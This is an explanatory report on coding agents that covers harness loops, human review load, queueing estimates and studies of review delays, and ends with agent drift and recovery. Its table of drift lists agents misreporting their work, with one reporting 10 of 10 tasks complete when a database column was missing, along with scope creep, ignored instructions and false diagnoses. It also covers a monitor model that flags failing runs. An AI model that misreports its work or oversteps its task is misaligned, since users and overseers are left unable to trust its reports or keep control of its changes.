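# Reviewing and directing coding agents: why human attention limits their output and how to reduce the burden

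## How coding agents work and where people enter the work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps until it judges a task done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used examples. A programmer describes a result in ordinary English, and the agent works for a few seconds to several hours and returns the changed files. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including giving the model tools, context, limits and the next instruction. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that can run the model Claude Fable 5. People still choose what the software should do, and somebody usually looks at a change before it goes into the product.

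### One bug fix, from request to merge

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from autumn 2026, gives the example of a command-line search tool that crashes on an empty search. The programmer starts the agent in the project's directory and asks it to make empty searches print no results and return 0, the code for success. The programmer also tells the agent to keep other searches working as before and to ask before changing the tool's command-line interface. The programmer does not name the file with the bug, because the agent can find it.

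The harness now assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process step by step for Codex, where the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permission rules, the current directory and the programmer's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. Here the first tool call might be a text search for "empty_query" across the project. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness checks the call against its rules, runs the search as an ordinary process on the computer and appends the output to the prompt. It then sends the whole prompt back to the model, which chooses the next step.

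The loop then repeats. The agent runs the tests that cover empty queries. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with what should happen. Its output (say, two failures and fourteen passes) is also added to the prompt. The agent edits a file, reviews the changes, runs a style checker and a type checker, and runs the full suite. At some point the model answers with a message instead of a tool call, which ends the turn. "Done" means only that the turn has ended this way, since nothing in the basic loop checks whether the message is true.

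How much an agent checks its work before that message depends a good deal on the harness. The UT Austin slides describe an experiment in which the company LangChain changed only the harness and kept the same model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The original agent tended to write a solution, reread it, decide it looked fine and stop. Requiring it to run a check instead of rereading its code improved the score more than any other change. This is one company's result with its own agent.

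Every round makes the prompt longer. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in one request, including both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a turn, as Bolin points out, and may fill the window. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version and loses some detail. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the product's manual, detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, so users should put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads in every session. The search bug is far too small for this to matter, but in a job of several hours, an instruction such as "ask before you change the interface" could be lost.

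When the fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request (PR), a code change submitted for review before it joins the main code. Engineers at Meta call this a diff; elsewhere, a diff is the line-by-line display of what a change removes and adds. Opening the PR usually triggers continuous integration, a service that runs the test suite and other automatic checks on every proposed change. A colleague reads the diff, may ask for changes, and approves the PR. Someone then merges it, which makes it part of the main code, and the new version eventually reaches users. If the new version breaks something, the team can revert the change by merging a second one that undoes it, but this doesn't restore any data the faulty version deleted.

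### Four points of human attention

A person can give attention to a coding agent's work at four points: setting the task, watching the agent and approving its actions, correcting it, and reviewing the result.

The programmer in the example set the task in a few sentences, but those sentences contain decisions that a person had to make and that the agent cannot find in the files. The most useful of these are acceptance criteria, which are checkable conditions, written before the work, that define when a task is done. Where they are missing, the agent guesses. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains further, and a new misunderstanding appears. One defence is a check-in, a point at which the agent stops so that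 a person can confirm or change its direction. Claude Code, for example, has a plan mode in which the agent proposes an approach before it edits any source files.

While the agent works, the harness can also ask the person to approve individual commands, but the evidence suggests that this is a poor use of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts, whereas they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

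The refusal rate in real work may well be higher than 13.6%, because paid testers in a practice environment have less to lose than engineers on their own machines, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. Those factors are less likely to explain why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where the classifier handles most of these approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

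Correction begins when somebody notices drift, the departure of an agent's work from the intent, scope or constraints of its task. The programmer can stop the agent immediately or type a message that it reads before its next step. Recovery, the agent's return to useful work, may happen with or without this help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users intervened up to early 2026. People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it run without any approvals.

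Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions could come from experienced users bringing harder tasks, since the same study found that people interrupt more often as tasks get more complex. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Across all tasks, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops).

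A person then reviews the result. According to the UT Austin slides, approving the plan and approving the result are separate decisions, and people often skip the second because they liked the plan. The slides suggest that reviewers decide before the first edit what evidence will determine whether they accept the change, so that liking the diff doesn't influence that choice.

### What code review is for

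Code review is useful even when a change passes its tests, because reviewers can find defects and suggest ways to make the code easier to maintain. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motivation for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, most of them small logic errors. Five comments concerned security. Suggested improvements, such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts, made up 29% of the comments. These improvements help the next person understand the code and change it safely.

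These counts come from one company and a different era, and they treat every comment as equal, though one that stops a data leak matters far more than one about a variable name. Other evidence suggests that reviewers' engagement matters more than the counts imply. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites research by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, which found more defects after release in components whose changes drew little review participation, including changes approved without discussion. This is a correlation, but it gives a reason to distinguish a substantive review, meaning a human review that includes at least one written comment, from a silent approval.

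Review also spreads knowledge. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning as a motive, and managers valued having more than one person understand each part of the code. When an agent writes the code, no colleague learns by writing it, and the reviewer may be the first human to understand it. The reviewer's job also becomes harder. Understanding the change was the main difficulty the Microsoft developers reported, and those who already knew the files gave deeper comments. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) adds that a reviewer can learn a human colleague's strengths and weaknesses, while a model's competence is uneven and partly random.

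Finally, review assigns responsibility. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) surveyed practitioners, who expected more automation but repeatedly raised the need for human oversight, some of them citing legal exposure. But an approval is weak evidence that oversight took place. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with the contract terms of seven providers and found nothing in the collected documentation that records whether a user did the checking the terms require. The platform records that someone with authority clicked "approve", but not what that person understood. The documentation for Cursor, another coding tool, describes a product that evaluates a change and records the approval itself, while Cursor's terms leave the user responsible for the evaluation.

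*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing code. It claims that agents can serve every goal of review more efficiently, for instance by writing explanations and updating documentation when code is merged, and that human review will otherwise become the limit on delivery. The claim about delivery is stronger than the claim that agents can serve every goal. An explanation spreads knowledge only if someone reads it, which again takes human attention. The paper's four goals (defects, standards, knowledge and team awareness) also omit responsibility, the one purpose a tool cannot take over, because nobody can hold a tool to account.

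### Inner and outer loops

The cycle of tool calls that fixed the search bug is the inner loop, and every coding agent has one. The outer loop is the process of deciding when to start the agent, whether to send it back to work, and with what instruction. The programmer made these decisions in the example, but software can take over some of them. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Loop engineering* classifies these arrangements by what the person hands over.

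| Arrangement | What starts the work | What stops it | What the person hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A prompt | The model judges the task done or needs more context | The check |
| Goal-based | A prompt with a goal | A second model finds the goal met, or the allotted turns run out | The decision to stop |
| Time-based | A set interval | The work is complete, or the person cancels | The trigger |
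| Proactive | An event or schedule, with nobody present | Each task ends at its goal; the routine runs until someone turns it off | The prompt |

A proactive loop for the search tool might check for new bug reports every hour, fix each bug and open a PR. Nobody would have typed the request about empty searches, and nobody would know an agent was working on it until the PR arrived.

People can hand over the trigger or the stopping decision without handing over the decision about what is worth building. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, separates a "why loop" from a "how loop". The why loop turns ideas into working software and revises the ideas in light of the result. The how loop produces the specifications, code and tests along the way, and contains smaller loops for features, stories and code. For example,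 deciding whether an empty search should print nothing or list every record belongs to the why loop, while choosing which function to edit belongs to the how loop. An outer loop can automate much of the how loop while a person continues to make the decisions in the why loop.

Morris then considers how people should be involved. Outside the how loop, they state what they want and ignore the code. In the loop, they inspect each line, which he thinks makes them a bottleneck because agents generate code faster than people can read it. He prefers that people work "on the loop". Suppose the agent fixes the empty search but misses the same fault in a neighbouring command. Someone in the loop would tell the agent to fix that command too, while someone on the loop would add a test or a standing rule so that later changes come out right. Morris counts such specifications and quality checks as part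 of the "harness", a broader use of the word than most. He argues from practice and gives no measurements, and the approach depends on whether people can express what they care about as rules and tests.

### More output than people can check

The agents of late 2026 can do long stretches of work alone. According to Anthropic, research agents at the vehicle-automation company Nuro work overnight and return finished PRs by morning. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which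 he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He finds that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a reviewer to spot.

Output of this kind raises the review load (the number of changes each human reviewer handles in a given time), but how reviewers respond is not yet clear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) found that on public GitHub projects people merged agent-written PRs several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less. The share of merged agent PRs without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. This fall may overstate any growth in care, because in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's PR was the developer who had launched the agent,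 against 21.5% for human PRs. Whether agent PRs get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

Suppose an agent returns one PR an hour and a careful reading takes thirty minutes. Two agents then fill a reviewer's whole day, leaving no time to set their tasks or correct them. Starting a third agent takes only a minute, but the reviewer must then either read less carefully or find a way to make some of the reading unnecessary.

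## Finding out whether human attention is the limit

If agents produce just enough PRs to fill a reviewer's day on average, they will still overload the reviewer at times, because PRs arrive in clumps and some take much longer to read than others. But work may also be held up elsewhere, such as by a slow test system. A team should therefore find out where its work gets stuck before changing how people review, especially because some of the remedies remove a safeguard.

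### How a review queue builds up

Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 changes a day on average. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time that a change spends with the reviewer, counting both the wait and the reading:

average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If 7 changes arrive each day, the average delay is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a day. At 9 arrivals it is one day, and at 9.5 it is two days. Increasing arrivals by 29%, from 7 to 9, therefore triples the delay. Reading takes a tenth of a day on average in every case, so the added time is waiting. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little time to catch up after falling behind.

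The formula assumes a single reviewer, changes that arrive independently at random moments, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. If changes came at even intervals and each took the same time to read, none would wait at 9 a day. Agents that work overnight and deliver twenty PRs at eight in the morning cause longer waits than the formula predicts. The formula no longer applies once arrivals reach capacity, and at 11 arrivals a day the backlog grows by one change a day.

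Averages over a whole team can also mislead. If two reviewers can each clear 10 changes a day and split 12 daily arrivals evenly, each change takes a quarter of a day on average, including the wait. But if only one of them knows the billing code, and an average of 9.5 of the 12 changes touch it, those changes take two days each while the other reviewer is mostly idle.

The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer keeps reading with the same care. Someone with forty PRs waiting may start to skim, which shortens the queue and makes the reviewer seem to have more capacity. A diagnosis therefore needs to cover both how long changes wait and how closely people read them.

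### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged PRs per engineer within twelve months. The researchers obtained the company's PR history and AI tool usage logs, covering 802 developers and 196,212 PRs.

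The researchers estimated AI's effect using a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on developers having started to use AI in different months. If a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 28 after starting with AI, while colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 22 over the same months, the estimated effect is about six extra PRs a month rather than eight. This works only if the developer's output would otherwise have followed the colleagues' trend. Output was flat relative to colleagues before adoption, which supports the assumption, but nobody assigned the tools at random.

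PRs per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues link a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, across all developers at once, and the study's design can't establish whether AI caused it. Total PR volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled. The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount to read grew faster than the number of PRs.

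| Share of PRs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

Because PR volume tripled, the number of PRs with a substantive review still grew by roughly two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of PRs that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

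This looks like a nearly fixed supply of careful attention spread over more and more code. But some of the change came from policy rather than overload, because late in the period the company began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval. The review figures are company-wide trends with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the output estimates are.

The delays show why a team should not rely on average speed. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit (the first saved change) to merge, and looked at the slowest tenth of PRs. The cutoff for that tenth rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in 2026. For PRs that received a substantive review, the cutoff rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall cutoff recovered because fewer PRs were carefully reviewed, so a manager who looked only at that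 figure would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

After the mandate, PRs that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. He and colleagues see this as a sign of the bottleneck, but it is only indirect evidence, since a general backlog should delay AI-authored and other PRs alike. The gap suggests that something particular to the AI-authored PRs slowed them. They may have been harder to understand, reviewers may have put them off, or authors running several agents may have been slow to answer comments. All three use up human attention, but more reviewers would help little with slow authors.

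### What flat reverts cannot show

Despite the thinner review, the share of PRs that were reverted did not rise. This does not show that the lost human reading had little value, because a change is reverted only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo it. A data leak or a slow corruption of records can go unnoticed for months, and there were fewer people reading the code who might have spotted it.

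Teams also repair many faults with a further change instead of a revert, and agents make such repairs easier. Bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6 times, while all PRs per developer rose 1.8 times. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that within two weeks of merging one of their AI-authored PRs, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The test is rough because it does not check whether the fix touched the same files.

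If PR volume triples and the share of reverts stays the same, users still meet three times as many faults serious enough to undo. Reverts also don't measure whether anyone still understands the code, or how hard the next change will be. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on tool budgets, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

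### Slower review at hundreds of firms

Most companies seem to have responded differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted coding agents earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Adoption dates depend partly on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots take, and Chen and Stratton argue that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm was going to grow.

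Their estimates rose as they added later data. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms up to March, agents raised lines of code by 30% and PRs by 23%. The number of resolved issues (tracked tasks that the firm has finished and put into use) did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase above 12%. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November version, which covers 655 firms up to August. In that version, agents raised lines of code by 44%, PRs by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the increase in resolved issues was borderline significant.

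The new estimate for finished work is slightly above the top of the range in the old version. The sample changed, and firms may have become better at turning code into finished work, so both estimates are rough. In both versions, though, finished work rose far less than code. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms had started to take on bigger tasks, which could have explained the gap. They predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average did not change.

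Much of the extra code seems to have ended up waiting for review. In the November version, the time from opening a PR to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms cut the labour they spent on coding by 22.7% and raised that spent on review by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

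Review at these firms became slower and more thorough, whereas at the company with the doubling target it became less thorough. Woodruff had argued that most teams faced with too much code approve it without properly reviewing it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now sees the slow queue as a safeguard that is working under heavy load. Bug reports stayed flat, which fits this view, although, as he points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and the data don't cover outages.

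People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. A firm therefore can't expand its review capacity just by hiring, because new reviewers first have to learn the code. Chen and Stratton interviewed an engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague got to the engineer's work about once a week.

### Too many changes, or poor drafts?

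Reviews can take longer because too many changes arrive or because each change arrives in a worse state. The queue formula shows why delay alone cannot separate these causes. Each of the last three rows below differs from the first in one way, and the average time in review is two days in all three.

| Situation | New changes a day | Capacity (readings a day) | Share sent back | Average days in review |
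|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 10 | None | 0.33 |
| More changes | 9.5 | 10 | None | 2 |
| More rework | 7 | 10 | One in four | 2 |
| Harder reading | 7 | 7.5 | None | 2 |

In the rework row, each returned change rejoins the queue, so the reviewer has 9.3 readings to do a day instead of 7. The two days exclude the time the agent spends on the revision. In the last row, each change takes a third longer to read.

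*Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated Pipeline Mag article about the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, points to the agents' drafts as the most likely reason reviewers are requesting more changes. Requests for changes per PR nearly doubled while PRs stayed the same size. If volume were the only problem, reviewers would take longer to reach each PR but would not find more to object to. The article also mentions a rival explanation, that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages. Stricter reviewers would send more work back even if the drafts had not changed.

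In the study by He and colleagues, by contrast, AI-authored PRs drew about 9% more human comments than other PRs but went through no more rounds of revision, which is evidence against rework as the cause of the delay there. The two results are hard to compare directly because He and colleagues compared AI-authored PRs with others inside a company, while Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after adoption. In Chen and Stratton's economic model, AI increases the amount of code and also changes its quality, and either effect can create a review bottleneck. They inferred the lower quality partly from how reviewers behaved, since nobody graded the drafts independently.

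The easiest remedy depends on the cause. If there are too many changes, a team can start fewer tasks, combine trivial changes or decide that some changes don't need human review. If there is too much rework, it can write better acceptance criteria and make the agent pass more checks before it opens a PR. If the changes are too hard to read, it can ask for smaller ones and clearer explanations.

Adding reviewers can reduce delays even when the drafts are no better. In the rework row, raising capacity from 10 readings a day to 12 cuts the average time from two days to half a day. Pipeline Mag therefore overstates its case when it warns that adding reviewers deals with volume and may miss the real cause. The real objection is that the extra people spend their time finding faults the agent could have fixed first.

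An AI reviewer could help with either cause, by clearing some changes or by catching faults before a person looks. So far, there is no evidence that it reduces the burden on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that those who used AI for review, or saw more of its comments, did not report less difficulty with review volume. Teams with the worst queues may be the most eager to use these tools, which would hide a benefit, and only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which left very few people for comparison. Even so, a team should not assume that installing an AI reviewer will solve its problem.

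### Why much more code yields only a little more software

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread. The combined effects for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents were as follows.

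| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. Plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort if the elasticity is above 1, but below 1 each input is of limited use without the other, and at 0 the scarcer one sets the output. The pattern in the table fits an elasticity of 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for human effort.

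A simplified example with a single stage shows how strong this effect is. The standard formula, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, is

output = [s × A^r + (1 − s) × H^r]^(1/r)

Here A is the AI-driven input and H the human input, both relative to their starting levels, and s is the weight of the AI-driven input. The exponent r is (elasticity − 1)/elasticity, which is −3 for an elasticity of 0.25. With equal weights of 0.5 and human input unchanged at 1, raising the AI-driven input to 2.8 raises output to (0.5/2.8³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.24, a 24% gain. As the AI-driven input grows without limit, output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so more code alone can't raise output by more than 26%.

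At that point, 10% more AI-driven input would raise output by about 0.4%, while 10% more human input would raise it by more than 9%. A team in this position gains far more from freeing an hour of human attention than from adding another agent.

The equal weights are an assumption, and they don't quite fit the real figures. Releases rose by 30%, which is above the example's ceiling, but a weight of 0.6 on the AI-driven input would raise that ceiling to 36%. People can also move time from coding to review, as Chen and Stratton found, which raises the human input. The ceiling holds only while the later stages still need people and those people can't give them more time.

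The elasticity also doesn't measure review specifically. Demirer and colleagues derived it from the shrinking gains, and the human effort in their model includes design decisions, coordination and everything else that turns code into a release. Some of the shrinkage may have nothing to do with bottlenecks. For example, a developer may write more code for the same projects, and many public projects are never meant to be released. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and it has only indirect evidence on quality. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

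### When the limit is somewhere else

Continuous integration can hold up work before any person sees it. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million automated runs by CircleCI, which sells a continuous integration service. Total runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main branch, where finished code ends up, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. More reviewers would do little for a team whose changes keep failing before review. But failed builds can also use up attention if a person has to work out whether the change or the test is at fault.

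Human attention can also run short before the agent starts. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI mostly speeds up executing. If nobody has decided what a feature should do, agents may sit idle or build the wrong thing, even if the review queue shows no backlog.

Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes a team whose agents produce about 50 PRs a day. The team's first problem was that work stalled at about 80% done. Cate found the stalled items by tidying the project board and emptying the column of tasks that were ready to start. Large features also did not move at all until the team wrote specifications for human review and cut the features into smaller pieces. Cate expected November's output to be about double that of September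 or October. This is one practitioner's account, and several things changed together, but the team would not have found either problem by counting PRs.

Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggests explanations that don't involve a queue. Engineers may use the time they save for more testing or cleaning up old code, and cautious firms may give AI only low-risk work such as minor bugs. In those cases, a gap between code and finished features results partly from these choices.

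### Records that locate the limit

Most of the evidence a team needs is already in its code platform, issue tracker and agent logs. A reasonable sample is every PR from the last three months, plus three months from before the team used agents heavily.

| Record | Points to a shortage of human attention | Points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Time from task creation to agent start | Tasks wait for someone to decide or specify them | Tasks wait for computing capacity or another team |
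| Time the agent spends stopped | It waits for an answer or an approval | It waits for a tool or a test run |
| Automated checks: duration and failure rate | People must diagnose many of the failures | Long waits for machines, or tests that fail at random |
| Time from PR opening to first human review | Rises as arrivals rise | Short and steady |
| Time from first review to approval, with rounds of revision | Longer with the same number of rounds | More rounds, which suggests poor drafts or stricter rules |
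| Shares of PRs with substantive, silent and no human review | Substantive share falls as volume rises | Shares are steady, or fell when a rule changed |
| Time from approval to release | A person must approve each release by hand | Releases follow a fixed schedule |
| Issues resolved, and issues reopened | Resolved issues lag well behind PRs while reviews queue | They lag although reviews are quick |

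Automatic comments can distort these figures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of review records. A bot that replies within seconds makes the wait for a first review look almost like zero, so the team should count only reviews by humans other than the author. It should look at the slowest tenth of PRs as well as the median, and split the figures by area of the code, because an overall average can hide an overloaded specialist. Timestamps also don't show how long reviewers spent reading, which may be ten minutes of a two-day review. To measure that, the team has to ask reviewers or have a few of them keep a log for a week.

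Little's law provides a quick check on the timestamps. The average number of open PRs equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each stays open. This holds for any steady queue, without assumptions about randomness. If a team opens and closes 15 PRs a day and has 60 open on average, each must stay open for an average of four days. If the timestamps show 0.2 days in automated checks, 2.6 days before the first review and 1.2 days from then to merge, they add up to the expected four days, and the longest delay is the wait for a person to start the review.

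That still doesn't prove that attention limits the team's output, because shortening the wait might only move the backlog to the next stage. The most convincing test is to relieve the suspected limit and see whether more work gets finished. Suppose two of this team's six reviewers handle half the PRs because only they know the billing code. The team could give both of them an extra hour for review every morning for a month and change nothing else. If the wait shrinks and resolved issues rise by more than their usual monthly variation, reviewers' attention was the limit. If the wait shrinks but resolved issues stay flat, the limit is probably later, perhaps in releases, or earlier, in choosing work worth doing. If the wait shrinks while the share of silent approvals rises, reviewers may only be reading less carefully, and the team still doesn't know what limits its output.

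## How agents go off course and how they recover

Every wrong turn that an agent doesn't correct itself takes up someone's attention, either while the agent works or during review. A person directing agents therefore has to recognise when one has gone off course and judge whether it will recover without help. They waste attention if they step in too early, and may have to throw away hours of work if they wait too long.

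### Six forms of drift

The examples below come from three studies. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions between developers and agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced benchmark runs step by step. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in daily use at Meta.

| Form | Example | Source |
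|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | A developer asked for pagination. The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer couldn't find the next page. | Tang and colleagues |
| Scope creep | A developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format of the whole presentation, which the developer wanted in landscape. | Tang and colleagues |
| Ignored instructions | An engineer told the agent to run a review tool in its thorough mode. The agent collected the changes and read the code itself instead. | Nanda and colleagues |
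| Repeated failing actions | The agent called a program that was not installed in four consecutive steps and got the same error each time. | Zhao and colleagues |
| False diagnosis | A website build failed with errors in named source files. The agent claimed that the files did not exist and blamed old settings. The next build failed in the same way. | Tang and colleagues |
| Premature completion | A developer asked for a full recheck of a feature. The agent reported 10 of 10 tasks complete, and the developer then hit an error because a database column was missing. | Tang and colleagues |

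Repeated failing actions are the easiest to spot because the same error keeps appearing on the screen. Misread intent and ignored instructions may produce no error, since the code can still run. Zhao and colleagues tested a second model as a monitor, using it to judge from the opening part of each run whether the run was already beyond recovery. The monitor caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. For ignored requirements, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. People may well do better than this monitor, but someone who glances at an agent's screen without the acceptance criteria in mind will probably notice little besides crashes.

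### Why agents drift

Many failures start with an early assumption that the agent never checks. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's directory failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The mistake became apparent only at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that there was no repository there.

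Unverified assumptions of this kind caused 30.7% of the failures in the study, more than any other error. Together with forgotten requirements, misread output and similar mistakes, they accounted for 57.9% of failures. In these cases, the agent had the relevant information or could easily have obtained it. A lack of knowledge or skill caused only 32.8%, and the rest came mostly from obstacles in the environment.

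A wrong assumption persists partly because the model receives the history again at every step, so the assumption is part of the input to each later decision. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of that difference is probably due to hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout, but we would also expect this pattern if errors carry forward.

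Agents also go off course when their context gets crowded. An early instruction gets less of the model's attention once thousands of lines of output follow it, and compaction may remove it altogether. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world and found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost details over long runs when no error reminded them. Agents seemed to stay on task when they had explicit progress counters, but they tended to forget side steps that had no counter.

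In coding, the evidence for this cause is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 14.9% of the failures began with forgotten or ignored requirements. But Tang and colleagues could attribute only 4.3% of their episodes to lost context, compared with 36.5% in which the agent had clearly received an instruction and still did not follow it. The logs rarely show why, so crowding may also have caused some of those episodes.

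Finally, the feedback an agent gets as it works mostly rewards visible progress. A passing test confirms that the code runs, but the agent usually gets no feedback when it forgets to ask before changing an interface. Tang and colleagues suggest that training has the same bias, because it is easier to score whether code is correct than whether the agent followed instructions or reported honestly. In their data, ignored constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems over time, while the share from wrong diagnoses and faulty code shrank.

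An experiment in *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct support. Training a coding model only on whether its runs succeeded reduced the rate at which it stopped to reconsider from 0.18 to 0.11. The reference rate at which runs went off course was 0.15, so the model had learned to reconsider too rarely.

### How runs recover, and how they fail to

*Failure as a Process* is the most detailed study of what happens after an error. Zhao and colleagues collected runs of seven models in three harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Three models were closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and four had publicly downloadable weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Of 1,794 complete runs, 610 succeeded. For each failed run, a model drafted labels for the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first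 visible sign of trouble. Two people then checked the whole run and settled the labels.

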